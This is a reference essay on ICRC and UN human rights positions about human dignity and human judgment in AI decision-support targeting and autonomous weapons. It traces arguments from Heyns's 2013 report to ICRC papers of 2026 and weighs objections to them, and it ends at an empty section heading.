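# ICRC and UN human rights positions on dignity in AI-assisted targeting

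## Decision-support targeting and the bodies that comment on it

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to help armed forces decide whom or what to attack. Software, usually called an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), searches through intelligence and proposes a person or an object as a target, and an officer then approves or rejects the proposal. An AI-DSS does not fire weapons itself, which is largely why diplomats have focused mainly on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) since 2013. These select and strike targets without human intervention.

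One objection to autonomous weapons, known as the dignity objection, is that killing people through a process in which no human decides on their death wrongs them, even if the killing is lawful and accurate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization with a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, has pressed this objection, as have several UN human rights experts. They have since begun to comment on AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS). The objection is harder to apply to these systems because a person makes the decision to kill, or at least formally approves it.

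### One strike, from data to attack

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) as a computerized tool that combines data sources and gives analyses, recommendations or predictions to a human decision-maker. Many military decision aids are old and simple. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always yields the same answer for the same input. Newer systems use machine learning to find statistical patterns in very large datasets, and the user often cannot tell how the system produced an output.

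Suppose an army wants to break up the command of an armed group in a city. It would probably follow some version of the joint targeting cycle, a six-phase procedure that Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo and colleagues describe in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, which the Asser Institute hosts. The commander sets the objective. Intelligence units gather satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and phone signals, far more than their analysts can read, and an AI-DSS goes through the lot. It might compare one man's calls and movements with those of known members of the group. As Nadibaidze and colleagues note, some machine-learning systems predict a person's links to an organization, or his seniority in it, from his contacts. This man scores highly and the system puts him on a list. He is now a machine-nominated target, a person whom software proposes for attack and whom a human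 must approve or reject. (Lavender, which the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza, is the best-known system of this kind.)

An analyst opens the file of a man nominated as a target. She can compare the nomination with a drone feed or an informant's report, or she can glance at it and move on. If she accepts it, planners estimate how many civilians the strike would harm, which some states already do by computer, and choose a weapon, perhaps using another program's recommendation. A commander gives final approval, a crew carries out the attack, and somebody assesses the damage. Machine output can therefore enter the decision at several points before the commander approves the strike. The ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one process, an error in one can cascade through the whole process.

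An autonomous weapon would change the later part of this story. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The commander would choose the weapon, the area and a target profile, which is a generalized description that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. She would then launch the weapon. Nobody would open this man's file, because nobody would know at launch that he, rather than someone else who fits the profile, was about to die. The ICRC thinks some of this ignorance remains even with a predictable weapon that attacks only objects.

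An AI-DSS differs from an AWS in that a person can know who will be attacked, but how much this matters depends on how carefully that person reviews the file. If the system's target list went straight to a weapon that attacked the people on it with no further human step, the combination would be an AWS, and one of the ICRC's sixteen recommendations of April 2025 would rule it out.

### Judgment, and the habit of trusting the machine

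In this debate, human judgment means a person's own assessment of whether an attack is lawful and should go ahead, which takes more than consenting to a machine's output. The ICRC calls a person who launches an attack solely on the basis of an AI-DSS's output a "human rubber stamp". To exercise judgment, that person would have to weigh all the information reasonably available, including the output. People in the field also speak of "meaningful human control", the demand that humans govern the use of force with enough information, time and power to intervene, but they disagree about exactly what that requires.

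Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question. According to the ICRC, it is especially pronounced under pressure and stress, which are common in war. The definition covers an analyst who trusts the system's score despite a drone feed showing children in the courtyard. It does not cover an analyst who has only the score, and training her to resist automation bias would not help her much because she lacks the information to question the output. Time pressure can cause either problem.

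Dorsey and colleagues write that human control over AI decision-support systems is "frequently superficial", because the systems' complexity and speed shape what a reviewer can question. This mechanism is plausible, but its frequency is unknown. Their submission is a short statement of expert opinion and gives no count of cases. A count would be hard to produce because, as they also complain, militaries disclose very little about how they use the systems.

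The ICRC thinks that careful use of decision-support tools could speed up and widen the analysis of information in ways that spare civilians, for instance with software that tracks where civilians are or recognizes the emblems that mark protected sites. An analyst who refused all machine help might well kill more of the wrong people. The ICRC does not want armies to give these tools up, but it objects to any tool that replaces the person's assessment.

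### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs the conduct of armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction. The parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)). In case of doubt, Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. A score for a person's likely membership of an armed group expresses doubt as a number, but the treaty contains no numerical threshold to compare it with. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt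 and Schauss (2019) argue that a single fixed threshold of certainty does not reflect how armed forces actually target, and that lawyers should not look for one.

The proportionality rule protects civilians near a target. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I forbid an attack if the attacker expects incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, but deciding whether that number is excessive requires weighing deaths against military advantage. These are different kinds of things, and the treaty gives no formula for comparing them.

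Precautions in attack put the other two rules into practice. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, must choose weapons and methods to minimize civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

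Whether rapid approval is justified depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". The ICRC's online casebook says that the word's practical meaning remains controversial, and lists the urgency of destroying a target among the considerations that may affect it. A rocket crew about to fire may therefore justify a very quick check, but haste is much harder to justify when the target is a man asleep in a house that will still be there the next day.

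The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations and remain accountable for them. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disagrees. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who must perform it, and argues that machines may one day perform it as well as people or better. He also argues that states' views differ too widely for anyone to claim that the law already requires human judgment. The wording of Article 57 somewhat supports the ICRC, since "those who plan or decide upon an attack" most naturally means people. But a defender of Jensen could answer that a commander who hands the analysis to a demonstrably better machine has done everything feasible.

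Jensen was writing about autonomous weapons, though, and his argument supports rapid approval less than it might seem, because he accepts that a person or a machine must complete the analysis. A system might compute only the likelihood that a man belongs to an armed group, and a reviewer might accept its answer in a few seconds. If no other person or system in the chain has weighed the expected harm to the man's family against the value of killing him, the strike would not meet the requirements of Article 57 on Jensen's reading or the ICRC's.

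An encyclopedia entry, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, lists 175 ratifications of the treaty as of June 2025. According to the entry, the United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and Israel has never signed. Some of the same rules still bind these states as customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that they are obliged to do it. In *Obligations of Israel* (2025), an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court) found that certain provisions of the Protocol reflect customary law and so bind Israel. The court also emphasized the fundamental importance of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

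### Human rights law in wartime

Human rights law, which sets out the rights people hold against states, continues to apply in war. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids the arbitrary deprivation of life. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the ICJ held that this prohibition applies in hostilities, but that the law of armed conflict, as the more specialized law, determines which killings are arbitrary.

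The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, addressed the same problem in its General Comment 36 of 2018. It described IHL and human rights law as complementary, and wrote that lethal force which complies with IHL and other applicable international law is "in general, not arbitrary". An attack that breaks the rules on precaution or proportionality also violates the right to life. Human rights law therefore adds little to IHL on the killing itself, although the words "in general" may allow exceptions that the Committee did not specify.

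Human rights law adds more on disclosure and investigation. The Committee wrote that states should, in general, disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, including how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. They must also investigate suspected violations. Under this reading, an army that scored people by their phone contacts would be expected to explain its method, even if every strike were lawful under IHL. In 2025 the ICJ again applied IHL and human rights law side by side, this time to Israel's duties in the occupied Palestinian territory. Türk (2025) drew attention to this in *Comment By UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk On ICJ Gaza Ruling*.

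### What "dignity" can mean

Lawyers use the word in several ways and often don't stop to say which.

Dignity can be the foundation of people's rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) begins with the "inherent dignity" of every member of the human family, and the Covenant states that human rights derive from it. In this role, dignity guides the interpretation of other rights, such as the right to life, but gives nobody a separate claim.

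Dignity can also be a right in itself. Article 5 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives every individual a right to respect for the dignity inherent in a human being, and Article 1 of Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable. A state could then violate this right by the way it kills someone, even if the killing did not otherwise violate the right to life.

Dignity can also be a standard of treatment. Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions prohibits "outrages upon personal dignity", and Article 10 of the Covenant requires states to treat detainees with respect for their dignity. These rules mainly protect people the enemy already holds. The man in the analyst's file has not been captured, and if he is a fighter, IHL permits the army to kill him. A rule against humiliating prisoners does not obviously apply to him. Anyone who thinks that approving the target in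 a few seconds wrongs him will probably do better to argue from dignity as a foundation or as a right, and will have to say what it entitles him to. The ICRC wants humans to keep control of decisions that put "life, liberty, and dignity" at risk, but it doesn't define dignity.

### Who speaks, and whom their words bind

Treaties bind the states that join them, and custom binds states more widely. Most of what people quote in this debate is neither.

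| Body | What it is | Do its words bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Humanitarian organization with a mandate from states under the Geneva Conventions | No, though its long part in developing IHL gives its readings weight |
| Special rapporteurs | Independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints | No, and they do not speak for the UN as a whole |
| Human Rights Committee | Independent experts who monitor the Covenant | The Covenant binds its parties; the Committee's general comments interpret it and do not bind by themselves |
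| Human Rights Council | UN body of 47 elected member states | No; its resolutions carry political weight |
| Advisory Committee of the Council | Experts who write studies at the Council's request | No |
| UN human rights office (OHCHR) | Part of the UN Secretariat, under the High Commissioner, Volker Türk | No |
| UN Secretary-General | Head of the Secretariat | No; he can report to states and urge them to negotiate |
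| African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights | Body that monitors the African Charter | The Charter binds its parties; the Commission's resolutions and general comments do not by themselves |

Statements that are not legally binding can still matter. Todeschini (2019), in *The Human Rights Committee’s General Comment No. 36*, calls the comment a detailed account of how the Committee interprets the right to life. A state that departs from it has to explain why its own reading of the same treaty is better. The ICJ's advisory opinions are not binding either, but Global Issues' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025) describes them as having significant moral and legal authority. The ICJ observed in 1996 that UN General Assembly resolutions can sometimes be evidence that a new customary rule is forming.

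None of these bodies can forbid an army to approve machine-nominated targets in seconds. They can say what they think existing law requires or ask states for new law, and the ICRC in particular asks for human judgment. It is unclear whether that requirement excludes rapid approval, meaning approval in seconds or a few minutes with little or no independent checking, or whether an army can satisfy it by keeping a person at the screen. No article of Additional Protocol I sets a minimum time. An analyst who had followed a man for a week might decide well in ten seconds, while another could spend an hour looking at a screen that showed only a score.

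## The dignity objection to autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria and UN special rapporteur from 2010 to 2016, asked states to hold off on weapons that select and kill people by themselves until governments had agreed on how to deal with them. Heyns (2013) called these weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Much of the report deals with legal worries, such as whether a machine can tell a civilian from a fighter and who answers for its mistakes. But Heyns also asked whether it would still be wrong to let the weapons decide whom to kill even if they obeyed international humanitarian law and saved lives on average. If it was wrong, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

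Heyns made this argument in terms of humanity, responsibility and the loss of each life, without using the word "dignity". In a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, he called dignity an irreducible value and wrote that human rights protect "dignified life". *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) develops the idea at length.

### A human being must decide

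Taken together, the three texts give an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Every life has a value that nobody can weigh against other lives, and a fighter keeps his right to dignity even when IHL permits his enemy to kill him.
2. An attacker who respects that dignity treats the fighter as a particular person, and not as an object to clear away.
3. This requires a human being, somewhere in the process that leads to the attack, to consider whether force is really necessary in this case and to take responsibility for the death.
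4. When a fully autonomous weapon kills someone, no human being has made that decision about the case.
5. Better accuracy does not make up for the missing decision.

Therefore nobody may use fully autonomous weapons against people, even against lawful targets, and even if the weapons hit the right people more often than soldiers do.

Premise 4, that no human makes the decision, is a claim about how the weapons work. The moral argument depends mostly on premise 3, because the lack of a human decision wrongs nobody unless the target was owed one.

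Heyns defended premise 3 partly by pointing to what people already refuse to automate. Judges may use computers to inform a ruling, but he thought people would reject a computer as judge even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a human judge's. He also pointed to the mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think it violates the right to life because a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge considers whether the particular defendant should. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, in part because this would violate the dignity of the people on board.

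These examples support the premise less than they seem to. The airliner passengers had done nothing to make themselves targets, and a convict is a prisoner who no longer threatens anyone. A fighter differs from both because IHL lets his enemies kill him on sight for belonging to the other side, whether or not he individually deserves it. Heyns knew this and answered that each decision to kill still crosses a new threshold because each life is unique, but the airliner example will probably not persuade a reader who does not already believe that.

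He also made a second argument, taken from the philosopher Peter Asaro, that does not depend on dignity. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing. Asaro reads IHL as implicitly requiring a deliberate human decision to use lethal force, and argues that because people may not kill without thought themselves, they cannot delegate the power to do so to a machine. A killing without such a decision would then be arbitrary and therefore unlawful, whoever the victim was. Jensen, who reads Article 57 as leaving open who performs the analysis, would disagree.

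Heyns based premise 4 on timing. He argued that the person who writes the targeting software or switches the weapon on decides about hypothetical people in hypothetical circumstances, and cannot know all the circumstances that will exist when the weapon fires. He also thought that including a supervisor in the procedure does not necessarily solve this, because the supervisor may not actually be able to decide. In the 2013 report, Heyns observed that a supervisor may be unable to override a machine that works in nanoseconds on information she cannot see, and that in such a case humans are in practice "out of the loop".

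Mercy is also part of the dignity objection. Heyns wrote that in an ordinary war the law must allow a killing and a human being must also think it warranted. Autonomous weapons remove the second condition. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a crippled American B-17 in December 1943 and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. Heyns called the case extraordinary and conceded that in modern war people about to be attacked often have no real chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He also called human compliance with IHL "appallingly low". Human discretion also lets soldiers murder prisoners, and nobody seems to have counted whether this happens more often than acts of mercy like Stigler's.

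Heyns gave different answers at different times about how much human involvement would be enough. His 2014 report to the United Nations dealt with policing, where officers have a much stronger duty to consider the individual before using force. It covered remote-controlled machines as well as autonomous ones, including the Skunk, a South African riot-control drone. He thought that sending unmanned systems against striking mine workers could easily look like "less than human treatment", even though a person makes the decisions when a machine is remote-controlled. By 2017 Heyns had tied the objection, at least in war, to the loss of meaningful human control. He wrote that the dignity problem does not arise where people keep such control, and that commanders may even have a duty to use the machine if it spares civilians. He could imagine that it would be enough for people to program the weapon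 and be able to override it, provided that events moved slowly enough for them to intervene.

### The ICRC's version

In August 2017 the ICRC brought philosophers, roboticists, UN officials and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch to Geneva for two days to discuss the ethics of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) came out of that meeting. It mixes the organization's own conclusions with arguments that it attributes only to "some" or "many", and most of the passage on dignity is of the second kind. The argument as a whole goes like this:

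1. A decision to kill, injure or destroy needs human agency, which means that a person intends that use of force.
2. Moral responsibility for the decision belongs to people and cannot pass to a machine. People can uphold it only if what they intend connects closely enough with what the weapon then does.
3. It matters how a person dies as well as whether he dies, and this includes the process that led to the decision. Killing him without human agency undermines his dignity, even if he is a lawful target.
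4. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, place or moment of the attack, so nobody's intention attaches to that attack.

States must therefore limit autonomy in weapons enough to preserve the connection between intention and result. The ICRC thought the combined concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people directly altogether.

Premise 4 again concerns the missing decision. In the ICRC's example of an attack on armoured vehicles, someone who fires an ordinary weapon chooses a specific vehicle, place and time, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits a technical signature in an area measured in square kilometres, during the next few minutes or hours. The ICRC compared this to using landmines, whose users know where they put them but not who will step on them or when.

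In this version, the target loses dignity because nobody exercised agency in killing him, and the objection would no longer apply if somebody had. Heyns asked for more. An officer might fire a missile at a truck full of enemy fighters, knowing exactly where it is and intending to kill everyone inside. Her intention is connected to the result closely enough to satisfy the ICRC, but if she never asked herself whether the attack was necessary, she has not met Heyns's premise 3. The two arguments lead to the same conclusion about a weapon that picks its own targets, but they could lead to different conclusions once a person is back in the process, which a later section discusses.

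The ICRC admitted that its experts disagreed about the point at which a decision has effectively passed to a machine. Some proposed instead to agree on a minimum of human control and work out what this required in practice. The legal force of the dignity argument is also uncertain. The ICRC based it on the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test for weapons or an ethical guideline. If it is only a guideline, a weapon could violate dignity and still be lawful until states wrote a new rule.

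### "Compassion and judgment"

The UN Human Rights Committee addressed autonomous weapons later in 2018, in paragraph 65 of its General Comment 36. It told states that develop, buy, sell or use weapons to consider the effect on the right to life, and gave the example of autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It wrote that these weapons raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop or deploy them, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant international law.

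The Committee's test in paragraph 65 is the condition after "unless", that the weapon's use conforms with the law, rather than the words on compassion that campaigners like to quote. Although no engineer is going to give a weapon compassion, one might conceivably show that its use meets this condition, and on the wording of the paragraph that would seem to be enough. In 2013, Heyns had assumed that such proof could be given and still objected.

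In war, conformity with the right to life depends mostly on IHL. Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to comply with IHL's rules on distinction and proportionality, but neither rule requires a soldier to feel compassion for the enemy. The Committee therefore treated the lack of a human quality as grounds for concern and left legality to be decided by other standards. Its paragraph lends some authority to the worry behind the dignity objection but does not adopt the objection's conclusion.

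### From ethics to treaty text

The ICRC had been asking states to limit autonomous weapons since 2015, but had left open whether the limits should be law or policy. In May 2021 it called for new binding rules (ICRC 2021). These would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force against people. They would regulate the rest, which in practice means weapons aimed at objects.

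For the weapons that would remain legal, the ICRC proposed several limits to use in combination:

- on targets, for example allowing only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars;
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area, and at what scale, which includes how many strikes it can carry out;
- on the situation, for example allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
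- on supervision, so that a person can effectively watch the weapon, step in and switch it off in time.

The position paper gives no figures for any of these, but it explains that the limits on time, area and number of strikes are meant to enable human judgment about a specific attack. A commander has to judge whether an attack will be lawful when she launches the weapon, and each extra hour, square kilometre or strike makes it more likely that the facts will change after she has decided. For example, a bus that carried troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. According to the ICRC, military practice already followed similar limits in 2021. Most autonomous weapons then in use, such as ships' missile defences, ran in autonomous mode for short periods, and many were fixed in place.

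The ICRC gave two sets of reasons for its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, starting with ethics. It described the loss of human agency, moral responsibility and dignity as "interrelated". It argued that agency requires "effective human deliberation" and that, without it, attackers do not recognise the dignity of their targets. This moved the ICRC closer to Heyns, since deliberation requires more of a person than intention does. The ICRC also borrowed his point that people sometimes decline to use force they could lawfully use.

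The legal reasons came second. IHL protects wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. People surrender in many ways, and a fighter can go from lawful target to protected person in seconds. The ICRC thought that no target profile could account for this, and found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations.

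In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that nobody should cross. No treaty yet existed when they renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. They pointed states to the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

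Meanwhile, the ICRC had expanded its legal case. In December 2025 it published a position paper on autonomous weapons and IHL. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) cites that paper for the claim that realistic lawful uses against people are hard to envisage. The working paper responds to a draft set of treaty elements. The ICRC accepted the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiation, but objected that it did not ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons and no longer restricted other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

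To fill the first gap, the ICRC proposed a paragraph prohibiting, "in all circumstances", autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines defines a mine in very similar words. The ICRC gave three reasons:

- The weapons would risk IHL violations against civilians and against wounded, sick or surrendering fighters, possibly including breaches of the rule against denying quarter, which forbids an attacker to leave no survivors.
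- Police and security services might acquire them, and would be unlikely to meet the human rights standard that force be a last resort.
- States, armed groups, criminals and terrorists could modify or misuse them.

The working paper does not include dignity among these reasons or use the word at all. It refers to ethics in the phrase "humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns". The ICRC's advocacy paper of June 2026, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, reduces the ethical case to one line about delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. It lists weapons that target people among those posing an unacceptable risk of violating IHL. Judging by these two papers, the ICRC now bases its stated case for the ban almost entirely on legal and humanitarian risk and very little on dignity.

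The omission of dignity doesn't mean that the ICRC has changed its mind, since it hasn't withdrawn the 2021 position and both of the 2026 papers are short texts aimed at diplomats. The ICRC noted in 2018 that many states are more comfortable discussing legal compliance than ethics, so leaving dignity out may be a tactical choice. Other advocates still invoke dignity. Human Rights Watch (2025), in a statement for a UN General Assembly meeting, named human dignity and non-discrimination as the two fundamental human rights principles that autonomous weapons would undermine.

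If the case for a ban is that machines cannot recognize a surrendering soldier, a machine that can recognize him weakens the case. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article on campaigning for a ban, recommends leading with the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, because it is less open to a "technological fix" than the rule of distinction. The ICRC's proposed paragraph would apply in all circumstances, but the ICRC's main legal reason for it is about what is realistic. A government could accept that reason and still ask for an exception, for example for a trench line many kilometres from the nearest civilian.

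The ICRC has an answer that does not depend on dignity. It argues that soldiers in a remote trench can still surrender or be wounded, and that a weapon with a narrow permitted use will not stay within it. Heyns made the same point using landmines as an example: a particular mine might have a lawful use, but the risk of abuse justified banning all of them. This is a respectable basis for an absolute rule, but it relies on a prediction about how people will use the weapons, and governments that trust their own armies tend not to believe such predictions.

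### Objections to the argument

**Dignity is vague.** If nobody can say what it requires, anyone can invoke it against any weapon they dislike. The first section of this reference distinguished several legal meanings of the word, and philosophers have more. Sharkey (2018) sets out differing accounts of human dignity before asking how they bear on the arguments against "killer robots". Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, describes a similar complaint about "humanity", which some scholars want to exclude from the debate as badly defined or too vague to rely on.

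One reply is that the law already relies on vague ideas. Chengeta traces the influence of humanity, and of the related African notion of ubuntu, on human rights law, humanitarian law and international criminal law. Nobody has precisely defined "excessive" civilian harm either, yet armies have to apply that rule every day. A better reply is probably that Heyns's argument does not depend on the word "dignity". He first made the argument without it, and premise 3 is fairly clear about what the target is owed, which is that a human being consider whether killing him is necessary. But this requirement is also vague, because it leaves open how long the person must consider the killing and what she must know. Those details hardly matter for a weapon that involves no such consideration at all, so the debate over autonomous weapons could proceed without settling them.

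Soldiers have long killed people without regard to the individual. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it and does not ask whether any particular man needs to die. A soldier who lays a mine does not even know who will set it off. If these killings do not violate dignity, it is hard to see why killing with an autonomous weapon would. If they do, the dignity objection also applies to most of modern warfare.

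Heyns accepted the point about mines. He thought states had banned them partly because no human decision was involved, though the campaign against them focused much more on the civilians they maimed. For artillery, he could answer that someone must deliberate at some point in the process, but not before every release of force. When artillery fires on a trench, somebody has chosen that trench and the time of the attack for a reason that applies to it. The ICRC draws the line in much the same place, by asking whether a person chose the specific target.

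This reply works, but it weakens premise 2, which seemed to require that someone think about the individual as an individual. Under this reply, dignity requires only a decision about a group at a known place and time. Some autonomous weapons then start to look acceptable, because a commander who sends one into that same trench for three minutes knows nearly as much about who will die as the gunner did.

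Heyns imagined a weapon that could enter a building where an enemy commander was among civilians, find him and kill only him. He thought this might count as meaningful human control, because a person had identified the target and the weapon would act soon afterwards in a confined space. The paragraph that the ICRC proposed in 2026 covers profiles that represent even one person, so it would apparently forbid the same weapon if the weapon selected and struck the commander by matching a profile of him. Anyone who wants the stricter rule needs a further reason, most obviously the risk of misuse. Heyns also worried about misuse, and thought it might be necessary to give up the weapon even in cases like this.

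**A more accurate machine may respect people more.** In a hypothetical case, human-controlled attacks kill ten civilians for every hundred fighters, and autonomous weapons would kill two. Refusing to use the autonomous weapons would mean eight more civilian deaths for every hundred fighters killed, in order to give the fighters a more dignified death. The civilians have dignity too, and they might reasonably say that respecting it meant not killing them.

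Heyns replied that human rights law does not always choose the safest option. It forbids torture even when torture might save lives, and it limits mass surveillance even when surveillance might stop an attack. He added that machines will still make mistakes, for which perhaps nobody will be accountable, and that people who leave the killing to machines will have less reason to prevent wars. The comparison with torture is shaky because the law never permits torture, whereas it allows the army to kill the fighter in this example. Only the manner of his death would be wrong, and it is hard to believe that this outweighs any number of civilian lives. Heyns seems to have wavered on this point. In 2013 he treated the wrongness of the process as overriding everything else, but in 2017 he wrote of "a judgement call about all the costs and benefits involved", although he still opposed full autonomy.

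The ICRC prefers to dispute whether autonomous weapons would lead to better outcomes for civilians. In 2021 it argued that comparing humans with machines is a mistake, because humans use the weapon in either case. It instead compared attacks on targets that a person has chosen with attacks on targets that nobody specifically chose, and thought the second kind was bound to be less precise. In June 2026 it added that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of the day had brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. Neither point settles the matter, because the first is an argument about how the weapons work, with no data behind it, and the second concerns high-technology warfare in general and does not isolate the effect of autonomy.

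The ICRC also pointed out that limits on autonomous weapons do not stop an army from using the same sensors and software to aim better while a person still chooses the target. This point is simpler than the previous two and seems more persuasive. If most of the gain in accuracy comes from the sensors and software, few of the eight civilians have to die to protect the fighters' dignity. The remaining hard cases are attacks on people where no human can take part in the decision in time, for instance because the enemy has jammed the radio link. Defence against incoming missiles is not one of these cases, because the proposed ban covers weapons that target people. The hard cases will matter to armies that face heavy jamming. Other armies can use the software and keep the human decision, provided that the person who approves the software's targets really is deciding.

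## How the ICRC came to address decision support, 2019 to 2024

The ICRC's work on autonomous weapons led it to address decision support. In a passage on weapons, the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) noted that the kind of software that could find targets for an autonomous weapon might also advise people who choose targets themselves. A ban on such weapons would therefore not stop an army from moving a recognition program from a drone to an analyst's computer, where it would make the same mistakes.

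The ICRC thought decision support was perhaps the most far-reaching use of AI in war, covering decisions about whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and even whether to use nuclear weapons. It also foresaw a "personalization of warfare", in which a system combines a person's communications, social media and biometric data to determine whether an army may target them. The ICRC already thought these tools could either help or harm civilians, and it described the software as unpredictable, biased and hard to explain.

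In 2021, the ICRC updated *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* to say that "over-reliance" on the software's analyses might lead to worse decisions, where the 2019 text had said that the analyses themselves might. The edit is small, but the ICRC's later documents continue the shift, paying more and more attention to the person who receives the output.

The 2021 version also describes the "moral buffer", the risk that people transfer responsibility to the system. This is close to automation bias, in which an analyst believes the system's score. But an analyst behind a moral buffer may doubt the score and approve the strike anyway because she feels that the system has made the decision, so better information would help her less.

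### Dignity as a reason, for weapons

In both versions, the ICRC wrote that people must keep their agency when armies use force, because this is "necessary to uphold moral responsibility and human dignity". The ICRC uses dignity here as a reason why states must limit autonomy in weapons. But the sentence comes from the passage on autonomous weapons, and the passage on decision support contains no similar statement.

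The 2021 version partly connected the two. After giving dignity as one of several grounds for human agency over the use of force, the ICRC suggested that ethical considerations about agency "may have broader applicability" to other uses of AI in war. It did not explain how they would apply when an officer approves what the software proposes. Its most direct statement on dignity outside weapons is a quotation from Google, which had written that fully delegating high-stakes decisions to machines could fairly count as "an affront to human dignity". Google's examples were legal judgements of criminality and life-altering medical decisions. An army that requires an officer's approval can argue that it has not fully delegated the decision, so the quotation applies to decision support only if that approval is a formality.

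The ICRC also concluded that its approach to autonomous weapons, preserving human control, "would also be pertinent" to decision support for targeting and detention. It reasoned that these decisions endanger human life and that specific IHL rules apply to them. By 2021, the ICRC had a legal argument for human judgment in AI-assisted targeting and a tentative ethical one.

### Experts, and whose views they were

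In November 2022 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights held two expert workshops on decision-support systems and the use of force. This was almost a year before the war in Gaza began, so press reports about Israel's targeting software did not prompt the work. In October 2023 the ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds observed in the ICRC blog post *Algorithms of war* (2023) that autonomous weapons had dominated the discussion and that systems supporting human decisions had received less attention. In May 2024 the Geneva Academy (2024) referred to a growing number of reports alleging that armed forces used AI to help decide whom or what to target.

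The workshops led to a joint report. Geneva Academy researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl drafted it, with contributions from Neil Davison and Georgia Hinds of the ICRC, according to the Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024). The joint report examines themes from the experts' discussions and aims at a "preliminary understanding" of the risks. It is best read as a record of specialists' concerns in 2022, not all of which should be quoted as ICRC policy.

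The organizers launched it on 14 May 2024 together with a study that the ICRC had commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contains his study, preceded by several pages of the ICRC's observations. According to a notice, the study does not necessarily represent the ICRC's views. The two texts differ in tone. Holland Michel concluded that the spread of complex decision-support systems was likely to "reduce and hinder" human judgment, while the ICRC concluded that "caution is warranted", especially with tools that recommend actions or make predictions.

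Holland Michel carried out his interviews in late 2021. He wrote that armies had not yet widely used modern machine learning in the most critical targeting roles, although a footnote cites a December 2023 press report about Israel's Gospel system. Much of his study is therefore a forecast of how such systems will fail, based on how the technology works and on older military software. The kinds of failure he describes are credible, but he had little evidence about how often they occur.

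### How the advice goes wrong

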